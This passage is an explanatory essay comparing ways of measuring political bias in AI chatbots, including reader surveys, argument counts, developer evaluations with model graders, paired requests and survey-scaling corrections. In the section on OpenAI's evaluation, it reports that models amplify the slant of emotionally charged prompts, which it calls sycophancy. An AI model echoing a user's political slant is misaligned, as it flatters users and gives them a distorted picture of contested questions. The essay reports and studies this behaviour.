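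For 18 of the 30 questions, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw it in those of seven. According to Harrison, respondents saw four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, and the second most in xAI's. The average slant for Google's and DeepSeek's models was too small to distinguish from neutral.

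The researchers also told the models to take a neutral stance. The new answers used words such as "complex", "balance" and "sides" more often. Respondents saw less slant in them and rated their quality higher, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. A developer can reduce perceived slant with a short instruction. It is less clear how much the substance of the answers changed, because an answer can include such words and still give one side the better arguments.

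### Does the slant come from the text or the reader?

A Republican might see a left-wing slant in a balanced text because it gives the left more room than the reader would. If readers' own views were the whole explanation, Democrats should see the same text as leaning right.

Suppose the text's actual slant is s, and readers from each party see it as h further toward the other side than it is. Republicans then report s − h and Democrats report s + h. If Republicans rate an answer −0.40 on average and Democrats rate it −0.10, s is −0.25 and h is 0.15. Democrats can report a left-wing slant only if the text leans left by more than h.

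In a later test of models released by late summer 2025, Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did in all five major models, but Democrats also saw it in three of them. Readers' partisanship therefore affects the size of the score but doesn't explain its direction.

The calculation assumes that the two parties' errors are equal and opposite, but both parties might expect any chatbot to lean left. Hiding the models' names prevents a company's reputation from influencing the ratings, but it would not remove a belief about AI in general. A researcher could test for this by mixing in answers written by people and telling some respondents that an AI wrote them.

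Another objection is that readers may mistake plain facts for slant. Westwood and colleagues reply that their topics mostly involve trade-offs between values, which facts can't settle. Two people can agree on every fact about the death penalty, for example, and still disagree about whether to keep it. Westwood and colleagues also note that Democrats, Republicans and independents all saw slant on many topics. This is weaker evidence, because a Democrat and a Republican could both recognise an accurate statement about climate change as something Democrats say more often.

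Hall accepts that readers may see a correct answer as slanted and a wrong one as neutral, and says that facts or principles may have to outweigh perceptions. He and his coauthors plan to test questions on which the facts are clear. Until then, the scores are best read as measuring how partisan an answer looks to Americans. Those perceptions matter to a company that wants both parties to trust its product, but they don't show whether the answer is right.

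### The same questions with different instructions

In June 2026, the Washington Post put the same researchers' questions to newer models. A journalist checked by hand whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments was 80% for GPT-5.5, 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

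The Post limited answers to 30 words, which left little room for a second side. A critical reply, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, repeats the test on two of the models and removes the restrictions one after another.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5: left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8: left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43% |
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
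| No instructions about style or length | 34% | 9% |
| Also without "fringe" questions | 16% | 0% |

The last row includes only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. One excluded question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. Most Republicans would also say no, so a model's "no" is poor evidence of left-wing bias.

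The third row also matters for the 2025 study, because Westwood and colleagues used the same instructions as the Post, apart from a longer word limit. One instruction told the model not to give "the essay" a title. The critical reply suggests that the word "essay" leads models to argue for one side, although the evidence for this was within the margin of error. Some of the slant that the 10,007 respondents saw may therefore have come from instructions that few users would give.

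An answer can also present both sides and still favour one. When the answers in the last row were scored more strictly, 73% of GPT-5.5's and 29% of Claude's showed at least some preference for the left. A count of one-sided answers would miss most of these answers.

The choice of country matters too. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes an analysis of just over 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 Swedish political issues. The 77 writing tasks included analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts. The researchers classified each text as positive, negative or neutral toward the proposal at issue, then compared it with Swedish parties' positions in the 2026 election campaign. The models were usually near the middle of Swedish politics, except for Grok, which deviated on migration, crime and gender. GPT,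 the most one-sided model in the Post's test, stood out here for writing mostly neutral texts.

The two results are compatible. The Swedish tasks left more room for balance, and a position such as support for public health insurance may look left-wing in the United States but moderate in Sweden. A model that writes mostly neutral texts might also end up near the middle because it seldom takes a side.

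### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

Developers who want to test every new model can't easily hire thousands of readers each time, so they use other models as graders. OpenAI published an evaluation in October 2025 with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative.

The grader, a version of GPT-5, looks for five faults in each response:

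- dismissing the user's viewpoint on political grounds
- amplifying the slant of the user's question
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when several are legitimate and the user hasn't asked for just one
- declining to answer without a good reason

OpenAI's evaluation combines the grader's ratings into a score from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). The score therefore measures bias relative to OpenAI's own written definition of objectivity. OpenAI also wrote reference answers to illustrate that definition and used them to check the grader, but even these did not score zero.

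The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Bias was slight on neutral prompts and moderate on charged ones, and charged liberal prompts had the largest effect. This is a form of sycophancy, and a test with only neutral questions would not have detected it.

The overall score doesn't show the direction of a model's bias. A model that amplifies liberal and conservative slants equally can get the same score as one that amplifies liberal slants twice as much and conservative slants not at all. Separate results for liberal and conservative prompts are therefore more informative than the average.

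OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 200 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 2% of the political ones. OpenAI acknowledges that the low figure partly reflects how rarely users ask politically slanted questions.

### Paired requests compare the model with itself

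Anthropic's test uses paired requests, such as one for a persuasive essay supporting one party's healthcare policy and another for an essay supporting its rival's. Its 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics and nine types of task, including arguments, stories, jokes and analyses of evidence. A grader compares the quality of the two responses, records refusals and checks whether the responses acknowledge opposing views.

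This is another self-relative measurement, since the reference point for each response is the same model's response to the opposite request. If q_L is the quality of the response to the left-wing request and q_R the quality of the response to the right-wing one, the test is whether

q_L − q_R = 0

A weakness that lowers the quality of both essays by the same amount cancels out, as a shared error does in a position score. In a position score, the cancellation can hide that a model has moved away from the public. It does much less harm here, because a model that writes equally weak essays for both sides writes poorly but still treats the sides equally.

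Paired requests also don't need an accurate persona, because they state which position to defend instead of relying on the model's idea of what an average Republican thinks. The model may still know only a caricature of the conservative case and write a worse essay as a result. A paired test would rightly count that ignorance against the model if the grader noticed it, whereas in a position score it would misplace one end of the scale.

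Paired requests also have a problem with reference points, because the two requests must be equally demanding. For example, a call to abolish the police is more extreme than a call for slightly more police funding. Evidence can also be stronger on one side. If a model declines to invent support for a false claim, its two responses will differ in quality, and the test may penalise it for being accurate.

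The main thing paired requests can miss is bias in answers to neutral questions. A model could write equally good essays for and against higher taxes, then recommend higher taxes whenever a user asks which is better. Anthropic's test includes some requests for opinions, but its main score compares how well the model serves two users who have already revealed a side. Results for two neighbouring versions of Claude suggest how far these measures can diverge. Opus 4.7 scored 95% on even-handedness in April 2026, and two months later Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its short answers in the Post's test. Anthropic replied that the Post's test doesn't reflect how most people use its products, and the results without the word limit support that objection.

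Even-handedness scores for Claude are now close to the maximum:

| Published | Models | Pairs judged even-handed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Opus 4.1; Sonnet 4.5 | 95%; 94% |
| April 2026 | Opus 4.7; Sonnet 4.6 | 95%; 96% |
| September 2026 | Mythos 5; Mythos 5.1 | 94.9%; 98.3% |
| October 2026 | Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | 99% |

The April scores come from Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) and the September ones from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The two Mythos models differ on about 46 of the 1,350 pairs, mainly because of humorous stories that argue for a political position and requests to persuade the user. Mythos 5.1 also refused less often than the other Mythos model (2.1% compared with 5.1%). Anthropic tested the Mythos models without a system prompt (standing instructions that a company adds to every conversation) and the 2025 models with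 one that calls for even-handedness, so the scores do not form a clean trend.

In the 2025 comparison with other companies' models, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Gemini and GPT-5 had no system prompt, while the others did. Anthropic acknowledges that such differences can affect the results.

Outside checks are limited so far. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article from an automated news site, reports both the October scores and a small test of its own. In that test, a grader from another company judged Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs. A result of 34 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate from about 82% to 98%, so the test is too small to distinguish an excellent model from a good one. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it was working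 with the Collective Intelligence Project, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Future of Free Speech to review how its models handle free expression, including in political conversations.

A single score for even-handedness doesn't show which side gets the worse response in the pairs a model treats unequally. Amayuelas and colleagues, who applied Anthropic's grading rules in several languages, also calculated how much more often a model refuses or hedges when a user argues against a proposal than when the user argues for it, which shows the direction of the unequal treatment.

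### When a model is the grader

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded all six models in Anthropic's 2025 comparison, including itself. The same bias could therefore affect both its responses and their grades, as when GPT-4 graded ChatGPT's image descriptions.

To check this, Anthropic had other models grade some of the same responses. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Claude Opus 4.1 on whether a pair was even-handed 94% of the time, and with GPT-5 92% of the time. People who did a similar task agreed with one another only 85% of the time.

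These agreement rates look less impressive after accounting for chance. The six models' scores average 89.5%. Two graders who each called a random 89.5% of pairs even-handed would agree on 0.895² + 0.105² = 81% of pairs. If the cross-check sample was similar, 92% agreement is a little over halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

The two companies' graders also gave the models similar overall scores, with a correlation of 0.86. But the comparison covered only six models, and Llama 4's unusually low score could account for much of the correlation. The graders also differed most on Llama 4. In the appendix to its results, Anthropic explains that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one response sounded neutral but avoided the task, or in which one side's arguments were clearly better developed. Claude marked such pairs as uneven. The graders had the same written instructions, so the disagreement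 comes from how each model applied them.

Hall argues in *AI's Political Architecture* that companies shouldn't grade themselves. A model may fail to detect a bias it shares, much as partisans seldom think of themselves as biased. He and his coauthors also found that models' ratings of political slant often differ from those of real Americans. Even if a company graded itself accurately, he adds, the public would have little reason to believe it.

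Anthropic's cross-check answers part of the first objection, since a bias that only Claude has would probably have caused more disagreement with GPT-5. It can't detect a bias that both graders have, and they may share some because models from different companies learn from much of the same text. It also doesn't address Hall's second point, since that would require people to grade the same pairs. But Hall's evidence is about how slanted an answer looks, and a grader that is bad at predicting this might still be good at comparing the detail and evidence in two essays.

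Other studies suggest that graders can err in either direction. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning, and that they correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. A grader that mistakes neutral text for left-wing text would exaggerate a model's lean, while one that treats left-wing assumptions as common sense would understate it.

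*Through the LLM Looking Glass* (Kennedy, Imani and colleagues, 2025) keeps people out of the measurement to avoid subjective outside interpretations of bias, and instead questions models about their own judgements. All the models it tested preferred Democratic positions to Republican ones. Questioning the models themselves makes the procedure easier to repeat, but it moves the subjective judgement into the model, where it is harder to inspect.

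Different methods can agree on the direction of political bias but disagree about which models are most biased. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, averaged four measures: similarity to the language of Democrats and Republicans in Congress, the slant of policy recommendations, the tone of texts about public figures, and scores on political questionnaires. A small OpenAI model graded the recommendations and the tone. The chatbots leaned left on these measures, as they did in the judgment of Westwood's respondents. But Rozado ranked two Gemini models as the most biased of 20 and an early Grok model as the second least biased, while Westwood's respondents saw Google's models as the least slanted and xAI's as the second most. Differences in the versions tested and the tasks may explain some of this disagreement.

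Researchers can reduce the risks without giving up model graders. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) had three models from different developers score each response, with the hidden details including which model wrote the response and under which experimental condition. It used the median score and had people check a sample. The median limits the influence of a single outlying score. Of these safeguards, only the human check can reveal an error that all three graders share.

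### What each method compares

| Method | Reference point | What it measures | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-generated personas | The model's own answers as a Democrat and a Republican | Where its default answer falls between them | The personas may be caricatures or share the default's errors |
| Opinion surveys | Real people's answers | Distance from the public or from each party | Opinion changes, and a balanced explanation has no place on the scale |
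| Readers' ratings | What readers consider neutral | How slanted a response looks | Readers may see accurate statements as slanted |
| Counts of left and right arguments | The scorer's idea of each side's case | How often a response gives only one side | Short answers and fringe questions inflate the count, and a response with both sides can still favour one |
| Party positions | What parties say about the same issues | Which parties a text agrees with | The middle differs between countries, and neutral texts may end up there by default |
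| Written rules with a model as grader | The developer's definition of objectivity | How often and how seriously a response breaks the rules | The grader may have the same blind spots as the model it grades |
| Paired requests | The same model's response to the opposite request | Whether both sides get equally good help | Slanted answers to neutral questions go unnoticed, and the two requests may not be true counterparts |

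## Correcting self-generated anchors with outside data

A researcher who suspects that a model's personas are caricatures can replace them with survey responses. Alternatively, the researcher can keep the personas, measure how far they are from real partisans, and use the difference to correct the model's answers. Survey researchers have made similar corrections for people since the 1970s, because two people with the same opinion may choose different numbers on a scale.

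### Candidates as reference points

In election surveys from 1968 and 1972, Americans placed presidential candidates and themselves on seven-point issue scales. Aldrich and McKelvey (1977), in *A Method of Scaling*, assume that each candidate has one true position, which respondents perceive with random error. When respondents turn this perception into a number, they also distort it in a linear way. One person may shift every answer to the right, and another may spread the answers too far apart. If X is the number that a respondent gives a candidate and Y is the candidate's true position, then

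c + wX = Y + random error

Here c corrects the respondent's shift and w corrects the stretch. Both come from the respondent's answers about the candidates. The researcher then applies them to the number that the respondent chose for herself:

corrected own position = c + w × reported own position

Nobody knows the candidates' true positions, so the method estimates them from all respondents together. Swatton (2023), in *Collected Notes on Aldrich-Mckelevey Scaling*, proves that this takes at least three candidates. With only two, the researcher can shift and stretch any respondent's answers to fit any pair of positions, so every solution fits the data equally well. A widely used program still returns the positions 0 and 1 in this case. A position score also has two reference points, labelled 0 and 1, and the model's answers alone can't determine where to place them.

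Surveys can supply the missing positions. If a researcher knows the average answers of real Democrats and Republicans, two personas are enough to calculate c and w. Checking that the distortion is linear requires a third group with a known real average, such as independents, because a straight line fits any two points.

The method fails for respondents who see no difference between the candidates, as 50 people did on Vietnam in the 1968 survey, because their answers contain no information about stretch. It also has trouble with people who place politicians they like closer to themselves and those they dislike further away. In simulations in *Aldrich-McKelvey Scaling* (Swatton 2022), the method still recovered the politicians' positions well under these conditions, but it was worse than newer methods at recovering the respondents' own. A language model's default answer corresponds to the respondent's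 own position, and it is what the researcher wants to know.

### Fixed descriptions as reference points

King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, replaced politicians with anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of invented people. They asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. Respondents also rated five invented people who lacked clean drinking water. One of them, Alison, supports an opposition candidate who has promised to act and is likely to win. Another, Moses, cannot vote and "suffers in silence".

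The Chinese respondents reported having more say than the Mexican ones, although Mexicans had recently voted their ruling party out of office. But 40% of the Chinese respondents rated themselves below the vignette character Moses. When King and colleagues compared each person's self-rating with that person's ratings of the vignettes, the order of the two countries reversed.

They also tested the method on eyesight, which an eye chart can measure independently. At 6 metres, Chinese respondents saw on average about as well as a person with normal vision does at 10.8 metres. For Slovak respondents, the figure was 8.0 metres. The two groups' self-ratings were almost the same, but the corrected ratings were clearly worse for the Chinese respondents, in line with the chart.

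To explain the idea, King and colleagues give a simplified formula with two vignettes, whose true positions they set at 0 and 1:

corrected self-rating = (self-rating − rating of vignette 1) / (rating of vignette 2 − rating of vignette 1)

The position score has the same form, with personas in place of vignettes. But every respondent reads the same description of Moses, while each model supplies its own idea of an average Republican. That makes a self-relative baseline more like the older "self-anchoring scale", in which respondents think of, say, their most liberal and most conservative friends and place themselves between the two. King and colleagues point out that this doesn't make respondents comparable if their examples differ in how extreme they are. Someone whose most conservative friend is a moderate will use a shorter scale than someone whose most conservative friend is a radical.

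Ratings of candidates and vignettes can correct a self-rating only if respondents distort both kinds of rating in the same way. King and colleagues call this response consistency. It would fail if people who feel inferior to the person in a vignette described the same amount of influence as "a lot of say" for that person but not for themselves.

### Does the default share the personas' distortion?

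In the earlier example of exaggerated personas, real Democrats average 30 and real Republicans 70, but the model's personas answer 10 and 90. The default answer is 40. The line that moves the personas to the real averages is

corrected answer = 25 + 0.5 × model's answer

This moves the default from 40 to 45, which is right if the model exaggerates all its answers, including the default. If it exaggerates only when it plays partisans, the default should stay at 40.

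The position score stays at 0.375 because applying the same shift and stretch to all three answers doesn't change their relative positions. If all three answers share the distortion, the uncorrected score was already right, and the correction only helps place the default on the survey's scale. If the distortion affects only the personas, the right score is 0.25, which the linear correction doesn't produce.

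An experiment on people suggests how to tell these cases apart. Kapteyn, Smith and colleagues, in *Anchoring Vignettes and Response Consistency*, asked members of an internet panel to describe their health and rate it. In a later interview, the same people rated vignettes that were in fact descriptions of their own health. If response consistency holds, the two sets of ratings should not differ systematically. Kapteyn and colleagues found that it held for sleep, but in other areas of health the results contradicted either response consistency or the experiment's additional assumptions.

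A researcher could have a model explain its default position without numbers or party names. In a new session, the researcher would present this explanation as an unnamed person's view and ask the model to choose the number that person would give. The researcher would then repeat this with explanations written by real survey respondents whose numerical answers are known. The table gives the expected results if the model doubles an answer's distance from 50 whenever it exaggerates.

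| When the model exaggerates | Number for its own explanation | Number for a real respondent who answered 30 | Right value for the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| In every answer | 40 | 10 | 45 |
| Whenever it answers for someone else | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Only when the prompt names a party | 40 | 30 | 40 |

The test works only if the explanation expresses the same position as the default answer. Human readers could check this by placing the explanation on the scale. A model might also recognise its own style, so someone should rewrite all the explanations in a similar style.

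There is some reason to doubt that the distortion is fully shared. In the pilot runs for the Lithuanian survey, several models favoured the middle of the scale only when playing personas, and in the 2023 study the Democrat persona tended to give higher numbers than the default. Neither result involves exaggerated party differences, but both suggest that models can use the same scale differently in different roles.

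A person who reports 40 may hold an opinion that other people would call 45, and the correction could recover that opinion. It is less clear that a language model has an opinion to recover. A researcher who only wants to know which options the model picks by default should use the uncorrected 40 in every row of the table.

### Matching personas to survey tables

Bang and colleagues, who found that simulated parties were too far apart, also tested a correction. Their method changes as few answers as possible to make the distribution for each question match a published survey table. If 90% of simulated Republicans say government does too much, compared with 72% of real ones, the method changes a fifth of those answers to "do more". A persona with a 95% chance of saying that government does too much ends up with a 76% chance. Personas that were more likely than others to give a particular answer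 generally remain so.

Whether the correction removes the excess partisan gap depends on the table used. Matching only the overall results of the survey of online workers left the gap at 1.60 times the human one for Qwen and 1.94 times for Gemma. Matching Democrats, independents and Republicans separately removed the excess by construction.

The party-level correction left other errors. Answers on unrelated issues were still 1.21 times as strongly correlated among Qwen's personas as in the human sample, and 2.03 times among Gemma's. Qwen's personas also gave less consistent answers than real people did. Giving each persona a level of political interest, a set of values and some stable departures from its party's views reduced the correlation ratios to 1.10 for Qwen and 1.30 for Gemma.

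A position score depends on party averages, so most of these remaining errors would not affect it. But once the persona averages match the survey averages, the score is the same as if the researcher had used the survey averages directly, so the personas add nothing on questions the survey covers.

A correction would be more useful if it also worked on questions other than those it was learned from, but Bang and colleagues' results give little evidence that it does. In one test, they fitted the correction to answers given without any news story, then applied it to answers given after a story on a subject such as crime or terrorism. The stories shifted real people's views on related government spending by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, but shifted Qwen's ordinary personas by 0.64 before the correction and 0.69 after it. The correction fixed the personas' starting positions but did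 not reduce their overreaction to the stories.

### Models trained to hold a position

Another approach is to create the anchors by training. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, trained a liberal and a conservative version of both GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model on texts chosen to reflect each viewpoint. These four versions and the two original models gave open-ended responses to 105 statements, such as "High incomes should be taxed more than low incomes". A Mistral model sorted the responses into four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer".

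The researchers analysed the results with item response theory, which estimates the properties of the statements and the positions of the respondents together. In its two-parameter form, the probability of a given response is

P = e^(α(θ − β)) / (1 + e^(α(θ − β)))

For agreement with a conservative statement, θ would be the respondent's position from left to right and β the position at which agreement is 50% likely. A higher α means the statement separates respondents on either side of β more sharply. A respondent one unit to the right of β agrees 73% of the time if α is 1 and 88% of the time if α is 2. Agreement with a statement with a higher α is therefore better evidence of a conservative position, and the theory gives it more weight.

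Wachter and colleagues used this formula to model refusals, and an extended version with four ordered options to place the remaining responses from left to right. The original GPT-3.5 declined to take a position 92.55% of the time and the original Llama 55.02%, compared with 0.42% to 12.56% for the trained versions. When the original models answered, their responses fell between those of their liberal and conservative versions. The researchers conclude that ordinary models mostly avoid political positions and are less biased than earlier studies suggested.

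The refusal rates are strong evidence that forced choice would have given a misleading picture of these two models. The evidence that they are politically balanced is weaker, because GPT-3.5 answered only about 8 of the 105 statements in a typical run, and a model can fall between two strongly partisan versions of itself and still be well left or right of centre. Wachter and colleagues collected 630 responses to each statement, but from only six models, and repeated runs of one model are less informative than responses from different ones.

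The tool measures bias relative to models its developers trained, as they acknowledge. If the conservative training texts had been more extreme, the same default answers could have looked closer to those of the liberal model. The tool's main advantage over personas is that the anchors and the estimated properties of the statements can stay fixed while researchers test other models. To connect the scale to real parties, researchers could ask Democrats and Republicans to respond to the same statements, then check whether each statement separates left from right in the same way for people and models.

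### What uncorrected scores would have to assume

Without correction, persona answers can show that a model tells the parties apart. The gap between the two personas' answers has to be larger than repetition and rewording would produce, and the researcher has to assume that it comes from the political meaning of the party names. Neutral questions and irrelevant personas can test this assumption. A model can tell the parties apart without placing them correctly. For example, the 2023 personas gave different answers on whether the rich are too highly taxed, but apparently in the wrong order.

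To claim that a model's default resembles its own picture of one party, a researcher must also assume that the model uses the scale the same way in all three roles and that no role's answers influence another's. Suppose the Democrat and Republican personas would score 30 and 70 without any effect of role-play, and the default scores 55, which is closer to the Republican. If playing any persona adds 10 points, the personas score 40 and 80, and the default is closer to the Democrat. The personas don't have to be accurate, because the claim is only about the model's own picture of the parties. The default also has to be reasonably stable, or the claim applies only to one way of asking.

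If the score changes between two versions of a model, the default may have changed, or the personas used as anchors may have. It is safer to measure both versions against the old version's personas, which requires saving the old version's answers before the company withdraws it. This still assumes that both versions use the scale in the same way. If so, even inaccurate anchors would give the right direction of change on a question, provided they are in the right order, but not the right size.

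A claim that one model is more biased than another is justified only if errors in the two models' personas affect their scores equally. Bang and colleagues found that different models exaggerated the partisan gap by different amounts, which makes this doubtful. Using the same anchors for both models would remove this problem, but the comparison would still depend on where the neutral point is set. If one model scores 40 and another scores 56, the first is more biased relative to a midpoint of 50, but the second is more biased relative to a midpoint of 46.

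The claim that a model is biased relative to the public needs the most evidence. The model's score against its own personas has to equal its score against real partisans, either because the personas are accurate or because their errors cancel out. The researcher also has to know where the public stands between the parties. In Pew's April 2024 figures on whether government should do more, the public scores (53 − 76)/(28 − 76) = 0.48. The invented model's score of 0.6 against its own personas would place it to the right of the public, even though it picks "do more" more often than the public does.

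A researcher would have to assume that the personas are as accurate on questions no survey covers as they are on surveyed ones. One way to test this assumption is to fit a correction to some of the surveyed questions and check how well it predicts real partisans' answers to the rest.
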